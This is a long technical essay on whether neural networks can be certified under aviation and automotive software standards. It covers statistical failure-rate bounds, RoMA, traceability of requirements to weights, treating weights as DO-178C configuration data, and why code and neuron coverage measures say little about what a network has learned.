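A thousand test rigs running continuously would need 342 years to complete the testing in the last row. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues this way against measuring the reliability of life-critical software. It also rejects the popular workaround of having several independently written programs vote on the output. The reliability calculation for that approach is valid only if the programs fail independently, which experiments can't confirm at such low failure rates. The same objection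 applies to two networks trained on similar data, and to the assumption of independent misses in the frame-rate example.

The bound of 3/n has other conditions that perception software often violates. The tests must resemble real operation, so a clean record in San Francisco is little evidence of how the software will perform in Boston snow. The tests must also be independent, and frames from one drive are not. If a detector tends to miss a person for a whole encounter, the number of independent tests in an hour of video is closer to the number of people in it than to its 108,000 frames. The labels used to judge the results must have a lower error rate than the one claimed for the software, which is difficult when a few per cent of them are wrong. The software must also stay the same, so a developer who retrains the network after a failure has to start the count again.

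### The case for statistical certification

Supporters reply that formal proof is not possible for large networks, so the alternative is no quantitative evidence. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that current AI laws require acceptable risk without defining it. They propose that an authority first set a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then use statistical tools to show that the network stays below that limit. Because the number would be public, courts and critics could challenge it, and a retest could overturn the certificate.

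One of those tools, RoMA, estimates how often a small random change to an input makes a network give a wrong answer:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of one input, with a limit on the size of the changes.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these values follow a normal distribution, and transform them if they do not.
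4. Use the normal distribution to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's confidence exceeds a chosen threshold.

A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category and averages the results. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights. Levy and Perl report that, on collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

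RoMA has difficulty establishing very small probabilities. If the 1% means one percentage point, it is ten million times larger than a target of 10⁻⁹. RoMA can produce smaller figures only by assuming that the distribution stays normal far from the data. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point about six standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme of a thousand samples will usually lie a little over three away, so a test of normality can't check the part of the curve that the claim depends on. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption fails for some kinds of input, and that the result depends on how the samples are chosen.

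gRoMA's average has a limit too. It comes with an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the distribution but requires many samples. In its standard form, a margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million inputs, and each tenfold improvement takes a hundred times more. As Levy and Perl describe it, gRoMA also assesses only inputs that the network classifies correctly, so a pedestrian whom it misses in the original photograph has no effect on the robustness score.

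These objections are weaker where failures matter less. If a function's failure has only a minor effect, a developer can plausibly collect 3,000 representative hours and honestly make a statistical claim about it. EASA will initially refuse applications for machine-learning components at Levels A and B, where the required testing would take thousands of years or more.

Aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit applies to the aircraft function, and DO-178 has never required anyone to demonstrate a failure rate for software. Levy and Perl nevertheless cite the limit and the safety record of software developed under DO-178 as proof that quantitative thresholds work for complex systems.

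## Can a requirement be traced to a network's weights?

A requirement can be traced only to all of a network's weights at once. Engineers can record that HLR-20 led to a set of images, that a training program used those images to produce a network, and that the car runs this network. They can't point to the weights that detect pedestrians, or pick one weight and name the requirement it serves. In ordinary software, a trace gives a reviewer a reason for each line of code, which test scores don't provide.

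### What a trace is for

Besides exposing missing and unrequested code, the links help engineers find the designs, code and tests affected by a change to a requirement, according to NASA's software handbook.

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a trace as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument that the code is justified. Writing even a short comment such as "LLR-31" makes an engineer think about the justification.

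Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C often doesn't explain why its objectives are enough. This applies to traceability too, so a developer who can't provide a trace doesn't know how much other evidence would make up for it.

### Following the links in a small network

The cockpit warning network is a test case for each use of a trace. It computes p = max(0, 2·low + slow + gear_up − 2) and q = max(0, 2·low + slow + gear_up − 3), and outputs p − q as the warning.

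p gives `low` a weight of 2. If an engineer lowers it to 1, the warning stays silent when the crew forgets the landing gear. If the engineer raises it to 3, the warning sounds on every normal approach. Both sentences of HLR-12, the one that requires the warning and the one that forbids it, therefore depend on this weight.

Now suppose the airline wants the warning only when the aircraft is low, slow and has its gear up. In the Ada version, the trace leads from LLR-33 to one line, where the programmer changes `or` to `and`. In the network, q alone now produces the warning, and p no longer affects the output. Before the change, q only kept the output from reaching 2 when all three conditions were true.

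Training could also have produced a different network for the original requirement:

- s = max(0, low)
- r = max(0, low − slow − gear_up)
- warn = s − r

This network gives the same answers for all eight input combinations, but neither neuron does what p or q did. Any trace an engineer had written for p would be useless after such retraining.

A person can still understand both versions because each has two neurons and every input has a name. In a pedestrian detector, most weights multiply the output of another neuron, which already combines many pixels. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map such weights to the functions they implement. Without that mapping, no weight has its own requirement, so a missing link no longer indicates unwanted behaviour.

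### The trained model as a low-level requirement

Dmitriev and colleagues propose a way to fit a network into DO-178C's chain. Engineers train the network at system level, before software development begins, and hand over the trained model as the low-level requirements. The idea comes from model-based development, in which engineers design software as an executable model, such as a block diagram, and derive the code from it. Example MB.5 in DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development, describes a similar arrangement.

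The proposal matches the definition of a low-level requirement surprisingly well, because a trained model consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can turn directly into code. For the cockpit network, one of the requirements would read:

- **LLR-41.** Set `p` to the larger of 0 and 2·`low` + `slow` + `gear_up` − 2.

The code follows the requirements almost word for word, so tracing between them is trivial. A larger network might need some extra requirements in ordinary text, such as a specification of the matrix multiplication library.

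A reviewer can't trace LLR-41 to a particular part of HLR-12, because it helps implement every part. In ordinary model-based development, an engineer draws each block for a purpose and can explain it, but nobody chooses the weights of a trained network one by one. Reviewers also can't tell by reading a requirement like LLR-41 whether it is accurate or consistent with the others. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that the trace from low-level to high-level requirements is lost, and their argument succeeds at Level D because the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply there.

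A developer could declare the weights to be derived requirements, which needn't trace to higher-level ones. But the developer would then have to send them to the safety assessors, who would have no way to judge whether any of the few million numbers is dangerous.

DO-331 lets developers use simulation of a model as evidence for most of the verification objectives that apply to low-level requirements, provided that they also verify the simulation cases. Dmitriev and colleagues think that running a trained model on test data could count in the same way, but they state that it doesn't restore traceability.

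Aravantinos and Diehl argue that there are no low-level requirements to find. Engineers use networks for tasks such as detecting pedestrians because they failed to break those tasks into requirements they could program by hand. Aravantinos and Diehl instead identify what gives the training software enough information to produce the network: the training data, the network's architecture (its arrangement of layers), and a "learning configuration" that includes the error measure, the random seeds and the software versions.

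| Ordinary software | Dmitriev and colleagues | Aravantinos and Diehl |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Written requirements | Written requirements |
| Low-level requirements | Trained model, including its weights | Training data, architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Code that implements the model | Inference code and weights |
| Where the explanation runs out | Between the written requirements and the model | Between the training data and the weights |

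In both schemes, nobody can explain the step that training performs. Aravantinos and Diehl compare training to a code generator, which engineers also shouldn't trust without an argument. But a person can read the output of an ordinary code generator.

SAE International and EUROCAE, the parent bodies of the committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning, state in their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) that a machine's low-level design "is not directly traceable to functional needs". The draft standard adds a separate development process for the learned part and covers software up to Level C. DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements apply from Level C upward, so the draft would have to make up for the missing trace at that level.

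### Showing that the aircraft runs the same network

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then write or generate a separate program to run it on the smaller computer in the aircraft. EASA's objective LM-06, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, requires developers to document every transformation between the trained network and that program, and to show that none of them degrades the model's behaviour.

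This is one of the easier steps to verify because the trained model supplies the expected output for any input, so testers can compare the two programs on millions of unlabelled images. If both use the same number format and do the same additions in the same order, their outputs should match to the last digit. The order matters because computers round after each addition. In the common 64-bit format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives a different last digit depending on which pair the computer adds first.

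The network on the aircraft can't always match the trained network exactly, because developers often shrink it to fit the aircraft's computer. If they round weights between −1 and 1 to one of 256 evenly spaced values, each weight changes by at most 0.004. For a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, the sum could be off by as much as 3.9 if all the errors had the same sign. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically off by 0.07 or less. Tests will therefore show close agreement long before a developer can prove it for every input.

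A proven tolerance makes a useful requirement. If the embedded detector's confidence scores never differ from the original's by more than 0.01, and the software ignores detections that score below 0.5, only detections that originally scored between 0.49 and 0.51 can appear or disappear. Testers can count the pedestrians whose scores fall in that range.

If the inputs are few enough, developers can check every one on the embedded program itself. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* relies on checking every discretised input to claim compliance with EASA's objective IMP-11, which covers testing the integrated model against its requirements. A configuration file assigns each allowed input to exactly one network or lookup table, so none goes unchecked.

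Bezzecchi and colleagues add that, under the draft aviation standard, developers can't settle this question by checking hardware and software items separately and must compare the model with its implementation after integration. Passing that comparison shows that the aircraft runs the network the engineers trained, but if that network overlooks people in wheelchairs, a faithful copy will overlook them too.

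### Tracing through the data

Developers who can't trace a requirement to a network's weights can still record how those weights were produced. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects documentation of every step from raw data through preparation and training runs to the deployed model. An investigator could use these records to establish exactly which data and settings produced the network in a particular aircraft. Aravantinos and Diehl note that in practice teams easily lose track of which version of a dataset they used.

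A requirement can be too broad to justify individual images in a dataset. For example, every image in an urban dataset traces to "recognise obstacles in an urban context", so the trace doesn't explain why any particular image is included. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest inserting a "domain coverage model" between the requirement and the data. It divides the urban context into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and each image traces to a part. If too many images trace to one part, the division is too coarse to be useful, and if too few do, it is too fine for the dataset to cover. They don't specify how many images are too many.

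Suppose a car fails to detect someone in a wheelchair at dusk. Investigators trace the model version to its training set, and the training set to DR-4, which required wheelchairs in at least 2% of the images with pedestrians. The set met DR-4, but only three of the wheelchair images were taken at dusk. That shortage is a plausible cause and a good reason to collect more images, but it isn't proven, because the record doesn't show what the network learned from those three images or from the rest. Retraining with more dusk images of wheelchairs could test the explanation, but it would also change the weights the network uses to detect everyone else.

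A 2019 safety conference rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper, and one of the anonymous reviewers made the same objection in the reviews, which Aravantinos and Diehl published with the paper. The reviewer saw nothing in the link between requirements and data to give confidence that the trained network would meet its requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl also assumed that the dataset never changes, which they admit doesn't match how developers build self-driving cars.

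They considered linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, which software could do automatically. They dismissed the idea because a list of images that shaped a neuron is no use to a reviewer who doesn't know what the neuron does.

One proposed alternative is to trace the engineers' decisions. Developers arrive at a network by trial and error, so they would link each version to the previous one, record its score on a chosen measure, and justify the change. The measure could reflect safety, for instance by tolerating a car mistaken for a pedestrian but not a pedestrian mistaken for a car. A reviewer could then check that every change was an improvement.

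Aravantinos and Diehl point out that a developer could cheat by submitting the final version as if it were the first attempt. Requiring everyone to start from a catalogue of simple networks and add one layer at a time would make this harder, but some designs work only once several layers have been added. The method also depends on how versions are scored. A new version can find more pedestrians overall but fewer in wheelchairs, and it would still be recorded as progress.

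### Could interpretability research restore the trace?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. They look for features (patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable) and circuits (groups of connected parts that together produce a behaviour). A complete and correct map of these would come close to the upward trace that the standards require. In 2018, Aravantinos and Diehl judged the field too immature to rely on.

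Recent experiments in which language models read a network's weights show how partial such maps can be. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model inspected the weights of small image classifiers and reported what it had examined. For one network that distinguishes cats from dogs, it followed the evidence through only 7 of the 77 channels in one layer. For another, which classifies satellite images, it estimated the effects of 10 to 18 of 78 hidden units on the outputs. These figures come from the language model's own reports and measure how much of a layer it examined, not how much of the network's behaviour it explained. Nobody had asked it to calculate the network's output for an input.

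One mistake would worry a certifier more than the gaps. The language model correctly found a feature that responds to green and feeds a particular output of the satellite network, but it treated the network as an animal classifier and labelled that output "frog", when the output actually stood for trees. A trace to a requirement depends on what a link means, and the meaning assigned to it can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

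*BlockCert* (2025) extracts a mechanism from one block of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and attaches a certificate that a small program can check automatically. The approach borrows from proof-carrying code, in which a supplier ships a program with a proof that it obeys a safety rule, so the user needn't trust the supplier. The extraction uses activity recorded while the network processed a chosen set of prompts, so a developer would still need an argument for inputs unlike those prompts. Someone would also have to connect the mechanism to a requirement.

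The opposite approach is to write the weights from a specification, as a person did for the cockpit network. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model does this for small networks, and each network comes with a certificate stating the inputs and type of arithmetic for which it is exact. The trace exists from the start because the specification came first. But the certificate doesn't show that the specification is correct, so a network built from an outdated tax schedule also passes. The network can fail without warning on inputs outside the certified set, so it needs a guard to reject them. The approach also requires a specification to start from, which nobody has for recognizing pedestrians.

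To use interpretability as a trace, a certifier would also need it to cover the whole network. With 7 of 77 channels explained, the other 70 would be like the unexplained maintenance branch in the cockpit warning, except that a reviewer couldn't read or delete them. The developer would have to repeat the work after each retraining.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, under its roadmap, the FAA expects applicants to show that an AI system's decisions can be traced to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. Under its guidance, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk if nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic.

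## Can the weights be certified as configuration data?

Developers can manage a network's weights as configuration data in a separate file, but DO-178C lets them verify that file on its own only if they can verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. Nobody can do that for a pedestrian detector. This approach is attractive because DO-178C has a separate category for data that controls a program, and treating the trained model as a low-level requirement leaves the weights without traceability.

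### What counts as configuration data

The standard calls configuration data a "parameter data item", which is a set of data that influences how the software behaves without changing its executable code, and that the developer manages as a separate item. The cockpit warning could use one. HLR-12 sets the speed threshold at 120 knots, but the right threshold might depend on the flaps. An engineer could put ten speeds in a table, one for each flap setting, and write code that looks up the speed for the current setting. The engineer could then change a speed by replacing the table, without changing the code.

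The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), a paper by a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, collects examples from industry, including files that define the data sent between components, list the optional equipment on board or set an engine's thrust rating. One example has something in common with a trained network. An engine controller with Level A software measures air pressure with a sensor whose errors can make the engine flame out. The manufacturer calibrates each sensor and loads a correction map into the controller. Certification covers the size of the map and the allowed range of its values. The values themselves come later, and the manufacturer checks them in the product's acceptance test.

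DO-178B had no category for configuration data. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the revision, DO-178C's new rules for this data apply when developers modify it without verifying the code again. EASA then withdrew its guidance on "Embedded Software Configuration Files" because DO-178C covered the subject.

Two objectives in the standard's annex apply to the file:

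- **The file is correct and complete.** It must have the structure that the high-level requirements define and contain nothing else. Each element must have the correct value, be consistent with the other elements and comply with its attributes, such as its range.
- **Verification of the file is achieved.** Verification must cover every element.

The correctness objective applies at Levels A to D, and the coverage objective at Levels A to C. In a 2022 paper on the difference between the two, the Forum for Aeronautical Software compares the coverage objective to structural coverage of code. As one possible way to meet the coverage objective, the Forum gives trace data that links each element to the tests and results that cover it.

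### Conditions for verifying the file on its own

Section 6.6 of DO-178C sets four conditions for verifying the file separately from the code. *RTCA DO-178C 机载系统和设备认证中的软件注意事项*, an unofficial bilingual copy of the standard, contains the full wording, which comes down to this:

- Normal-range tests show that the code correctly handles every file with the defined structure and attributes.
- The code is robust with respect to the structure and attributes of the files.
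- Developers can verify all the behaviour of the code that results from the file's contents.
- The project's records allow developers to manage the file separately.

If any condition is not met, developers should verify the code and the file together. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) instructs certification engineers to confirm that developers who want to verify them separately have met every condition.

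This approach seems to suit neural networks. Inference code only multiplies, adds and compares, so it is short, and the same code can run any network with the same layers. Once engineers have verified that code, the remaining difficulty is all in the weights file, which they can replace after each retraining.

Valot, Mechouche and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, make this case in detail in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026). Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their weight, so operators rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. The network estimates the weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times over about 12 seconds. The team assumed Level C.

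One argument for putting the network's weights in a parameter data item is that they will probably change more often than the algorithm. Another is that they are pure data. With the weights in their own item, retraining doesn't change the records for the code.

Their work suggests that developers can meet the conditions on the code. One danger is that a file could make a sum too large for the computer's number format. The original design allowed this because one of its functions had no upper limit. The team replaced it with a function that keeps every result between 0 and 1. Every number that enters a weighted sum is then in that range, so the sum can't exceed the combined size of the weights plus the bias. The team requires the combined size of the weights to stay below its value before training, and checks the file against that limit. They then follow the range of possible values through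 the network, as in the proof for the cockpit network, to show that every sum fits the number format.

The tests also have to cover the compiler settings. The team tried nine combinations of processor, compiler, settings and number format, and eight reproduced the trained network's outputs exactly on the test data. In the ninth, the compiler merged multiplications and additions into single steps, which round differently, so the same weights produced different outputs.

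Managing the weights file separately is mostly straightforward. The team gives it a checksum, a number computed from its contents, which the aircraft's computer checks at power-on. However, the linker combines the weights with the compiled code into one executable. A strict reviewer could object that each retraining therefore changes the executable, which updating a parameter data item is not supposed to do.

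Valot and colleagues list only the conditions on robustness and separate management, and they don't argue that their network meets the remaining condition, on behaviour.

### Verifying all the behaviour

Dmitriev and colleagues reject the category for weights because of this condition. They consider it practical to verify all the resulting behaviour for simple parameter sets of limited size, but this is "deemed impossible" for large models that people can't comprehend. They therefore leave parameter data items out of their certification scheme.

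That conclusion goes slightly further than the standard, because the condition applies only to verifying the weights separately from the code. Developers who can't meet it may still keep the weights in a separate file, but they have to verify that file together with the code.

Valot and colleagues in effect do this. They test the complete estimator on 2,110 samples and report an average error of 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight (190 kg for a 10-tonne helicopter), against a limit of 3%. This is useful evidence about average performance on similar flights, but it doesn't come close to covering all of the estimator's behaviour. Each input consists of 14 × 25 = 350 numbers, and even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2³⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁵, possible inputs. A tester also couldn't work out the right answer for an arbitrary input. Valot and colleagues state that they can't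 specify an expected output for a specific input, which is why their requirements are statistical.

The checks on the file itself show much less. If every number in it were zero, the file would still meet the size limit, have a valid checksum and never cause an overflow, but the estimator would report the empty weight for every helicopter. Only the performance test would expose the fault, and that test runs the code and the file together.

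### What is the correct value of a weight?

The correctness objective is hard to apply even to tiny networks, because a weight need not have one correct value. The cockpit network has ten numbers: three weights and a bias for p, three weights and a bias for q, and the two weights that combine them into p − q. If an engineer multiplies p's four numbers by 3 and divides its output weight by 3, every input still produces the same warning as before. The alternative network with s and r also has ten numbers, most of them different from the original network's. The first number in the file could therefore be 2, 6 or 1, and all three files would be correct. A reviewer can only judge the ten numbers as a set, by running the network.

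Under a note in section 6.6, the attributes of certain data elements may be the only aspect that needs verification. This makes sense only where any value within the range is acceptable. The file of zeros shows that this isn't true of weights, so a range check alone can't meet the objective for them.

The coverage objective is too easy to meet. A typical network uses all its weights for every input, so a single test covers the entire weight file. The trace data that the Forum for Aeronautical Software describes would link every weight to every test, so a reviewer would learn nothing from it about any individual weight.

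### From ten entries to millions

Each entry in the table of ten warning speeds has a meaning. A requirement can state that the threshold at the third flap setting is 130 knots, and a reviewer can check the entry against it. A wrong entry affects only one flap setting, so the table is correct if all ten entries are.

This still works for much larger tables. An engineer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation describes the lookup table of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system, as based on five variables and loaded into the avionics in advance. Suppose such a table had 55 million entries, about the number of input combinations Stefani and colleagues counted for their five-input system. A person checking one entry a second without a break would need 21 months. A program that recalculated the table independently could compare a million entries a second and finish in under a minute. If the code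 blends neighbouring entries for situations that fall between them, its output always lies between those entries, so checking the entries also limits the output for those situations.

A network has no such local structure, since one weight can affect the answer to almost any input. Developers can verify its behaviour only by running it or proving something about it, and both require knowing the correct output.

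| Data file | What fixes the correct output | Can developers verify all the resulting behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten warning speeds | A requirement for each entry | Yes, by reading the table |
| Cockpit network, ten numbers | HLR-12 | Yes, by running all eight inputs |
| Collision-avoidance table | The calculation that produced it | Yes, entry by entry, with software |
| Helicopter weight estimator | Known weights for a sample of flights | No |
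| Pedestrian detector, millions of weights | Human labels for a sample of images | No |

The argument for separate verification requires a source of correct outputs for every input. This requirement matters more than the number of weights. The helicopter estimator would not meet it however few weights it had, while developers have run small collision-avoidance networks on every input in a discretised set. Size becomes the obstacle when a full specification exists but there are too many inputs to run and the network is too large for a proof.

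The engine controller's correction map is a poor precedent for weights, even though its numbers also come from data rather than from a programmer. Each value in the map belongs to a particular temperature and pressure, so the factory can reproduce those conditions and check whether the corrected reading is right. A pedestrian detector's weights don't each correspond to a situation that anyone could set up in a factory.

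The developer could instead rely on the tool that fills the file. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that if nobody verifies the file against the two objectives, the developer has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy. For weights, that tool is the training program. Qualification could show that the program reduces the error on the examples as designed. But even a flawless training program would produce a poor detector from a dataset with only three images of wheelchairs at dusk.

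### What the label changes

Classing the weights as data reduces the work of verifying the code. If a retrained file keeps the same structure and attributes, the tests of the inference code remain valid. Adding a layer changes the structure, so developers have to analyse whether the code needs to be modified and verified again.

This relief does not extend to the file itself. The Forum notes that changing a file whose contents were part of the original certification requires an impact analysis, reverification and recertification. A developer who retrains the helicopter estimator would therefore have to repeat the performance tests, even though no code had changed.

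At Level D, classifying the weights as configuration data adds an objective. The objectives for low-level requirements don't apply there, but the objective that a parameter data item file be correct and complete does. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* explains that the standard's writers placed the file's definition among the high-level requirements so that this objective would apply at Level D. A Level D developer is therefore better off not calling the weights data. Doing so is more tempting at Level C, where the low-level requirements must trace to the high-level ones.

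In their slides on the draft aviation standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE state that "once deployed, an ML model is software", and that it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Developers can still store the weights in a separate file, because DO-178C also expects them to plan for the software level of a parameter data item, but they can't justify less assurance for the weights on the grounds that they are data. SAE and EUROCAE also equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds, so "correct" here means that the model meets those thresholds, not that every weight has the right value.

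Classifying the weights as configuration data therefore changes which evidence developers can reuse after retraining, but not which evidence they need about the network's behaviour. For HLR-20, they would still need representative images, trustworthy labels and an argument about the pedestrians they didn't test.

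## What does structural coverage measure on a neural network?

Structural coverage on a neural network measures how much of the inference code the tests have run. This code only multiplies, adds and compares, so a handful of tests can run all of it and even achieve MC/DC, which DO-178C requires at Level A. Full coverage gives almost no information about what the network learned, because training changes the weights, not the code. Since 2017, researchers have proposed measures that count neurons instead of lines of code, but there is little experimental evidence that a high score means a well-tested network.

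### One test can cover all the code

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a small example with two inputs, x and y, and two layers of three neurons:

- n1 = max(0, 4x + y)
- n2 = max(0, −2y)
- n3 = max(0, y − x)
- n4 = max(0, 2·n1 − 7·n2 + n3)
- n5 = max(0, 3·n1 + 6·n2 − 5·n3)
- n6 = max(0, 4·n2 + 9·n3 − n1)

Nobody writes a line of code per neuron for a network of useful size. A programmer writes one loop and runs it for each layer with that layer's weights:

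```
for n in 1 .. 3 loop
   total := 0.0;
   for i in 1 .. inputs loop
      total := total + weight(i, n) * input(i);
   end loop;
   if total > 0.0 then
      output(n) := total;
   else
      output(n) := 0.0;
   end if;
end loop;
```

On the test x = 0, y = 1, neurons n1, n3, n4 and n6 have positive totals and take the first branch, while n2 and n5 take the second. This one test runs every statement and produces both outcomes of the `if`. It also achieves MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition and nothing else can mask its effect. If the programmer writes `output(n) := max(0.0, total)` instead, this code has no branch, and any input runs every statement.

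The tests (0, 1) and (0, −1) achieve full coverage whether the network's weights are trained or random. They give each neuron in the first layer two totals of equal size and opposite sign, so one test switches the neuron on and the other switches it off, unless its weight for y is exactly zero.

Tests, not coverage, are meant to detect the random network's wrong outputs. But in ordinary software, coverage measures the code that determines the program's behaviour. When the programmer added a maintenance mode to the cockpit warning, the program gained a line that no test had run. Retraining a network can add or remove a behaviour without changing a line of code, so a coverage report on the inference code applies equally to every network with the same layers.

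MC/DC is achievable on inference code but uninformative about learned behaviour. Dmitriev and colleagues consider DO-178C's structural coverage objectives achievable for a network but "generally not representative", and they call for additional activities to detect unintended functionality. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100% coverage.

Structural coverage is still useful for checking the inference code. If that code came from a general library that supports a dozen types of neuron, and the aircraft's network uses only one, coverage would show that the tests never ran the code for the other eleven. The team would then have to remove that code or justify keeping it.

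### Giving each neuron its own branch

A developer could try to make coverage more demanding by unrolling the loops, so that each neuron has its own `if`. The example then has six decisions instead of one, and a single test no longer covers them all. Three tests do:

| Test (x, y) | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | n5 | n6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| (0, −1) | off | on | off | off | on | on |
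| (0.1, 0) | on | off | off | on | on | off |

Every column contains both "on" and "off", so the tests achieve full branch coverage and MC/DC on the unrolled code. They exercise three of the 2⁶ = 64 on/off combinations of six neurons, though not all 64 can occur, because two inputs determine all six neurons. A network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, yet two tests would cover all its branches if each neuron were on in one test and off in the other.

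Ordinary programs have the same problem in principle. A program with 300 independent `if` statements in a row has 2³⁰⁰ paths, and DO-178C does not require tests of every path. But a programmer writes each branch for a reason, and a reviewer can often see that two branches are unrelated. In a network, each neuron's output usually feeds every neuron in the next layer, so the combinations determine the behaviour. Sun and colleagues compare testing every on/off pattern to path coverage and consider it computationally intractable.

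### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage, the first substitute designed for networks. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons with output above t in at least one test) / (number of neurons)

With t = 0, the test (0, 1) covers four of the six neurons in the example, or 67%. Adding (0, −1) raises the score to 100%. Covering every neuron is easier than covering every branch of the unrolled code, because it doesn't require a test that switches n6 off.

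Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with code coverage on 15 networks that classified digits, photographs, PDF files or Android apps, or steered a car. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of each network's Python code, while neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%. The researchers concluded that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thorough tests are. The results show that neuron coverage is harder to bring to 100% at this threshold, but that alone doesn't make it informative.

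Neuron coverage reflects, to some extent, how varied the inputs are. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 activated neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46.

The score depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured coverage on the same ordinary test images at four thresholds, after scaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. Average coverage across eight networks was 86% at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75. No safety requirement determines which threshold is right.

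Full coverage can also be quick to reach. The software of Pei and colleagues started from 35 photographs and took 43 seconds on a laptop to reach 100% neuron coverage of an image classifier with about 94,000 neurons. They excluded the fully connected layers because some neurons there were very hard to activate. A certifier would need a reason to believe that such a short search had tested the network thoroughly.

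### Finer measures

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed five more demanding measures. Three of them concern individual neurons and require first running the training data through the network to record each neuron's lowest and highest output. The range between them is called the neuron's major function region. A test that pushes the neuron's output outside this range reaches a corner-case region.

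| Measure | What the tests should achieve | Score |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Reach each of k equal sections of every neuron's training range | Sections reached / (k × neurons) |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Push every neuron above its training range and below it | (Neurons that went above + neurons that went below) / (2 × neurons) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Push every neuron above its training range | Neurons that went above / neurons |
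| Top-k neuron coverage | Make every neuron one of the k most active in its layer at least once | Neurons that achieved this / neurons |
| Top-k neuron patterns | Produce many different combinations of the most active neurons | Number of combinations |

The first measure depends heavily on the number of tests. Ma and colleagues divided each neuron's range into 10,000 sections and tested two photograph classifiers with 5,000 images. Each image can reach only one section per neuron, so 5,000 images could cover at most 50% of the sections. The scores were 13.5% and 22.8%. Neuron boundary coverage can't reach 100% if a neuron of the type in the example has output 0 for any training image, because no test can make its output lower.

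Sun and colleagues developed four criteria modelled on MC/DC. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer below as its conditions. A pair of tests has to show that a change in one lower neuron coincides with a change in the upper one. A change can be a switch between on and off or a large change in value, and the developer chooses what counts as large.

| Criterion | Layer below | Upper neuron |
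|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Only the chosen neuron switches | Switches |
| Value-sign | No neuron switches, but the chosen neuron's value changes a lot | Switches |
| Sign-value | Only the chosen neuron switches | Does not switch, but its value changes a lot |
| Value-value | No neuron switches, but the chosen neuron's value changes a lot | Does not switch, but its value changes a lot |

The score for each criterion is the fraction of neuron pairs in neighbouring layers that the tests cover. Two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 such pairs, so these criteria require many more tests than neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches must have been on in one of the two tests.

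They present sign-sign coverage as evidence that the lower neuron independently affects the upper one, but their own worked example contradicts this. The example covers the pair n1 and n4 with the tests (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). From the first test to the second, n1 switches off, while n2 and n3 do not switch because the definition counts a total of exactly 0 as on. The total of n4 falls from 0.8 to −14, so n4 switches off and the pair counts as covered. But the −14 comes entirely from n2, whose value rose from 0 to 2 and is weighted by −7. If only n1 had changed, the total would have been 0 and n4 would have stayed on.

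In MC/DC, a condition that keeps its value can't cause a change in the decision. But a neuron can stay on while its output changes by any amount, so the analogy between neurons and conditions fails on the property that the argument depends on.

Sun and colleagues tried the criteria on ten digit classifiers with at least 97% accuracy. Their software generated tests that covered between 86.7% and 100% of the neuron pairs, and between 2.4% and 21.1% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. For value-value coverage, they did not require a large change in the lower neuron's value, so one pair of tests could cover an upper neuron together with every neuron in the layer below.

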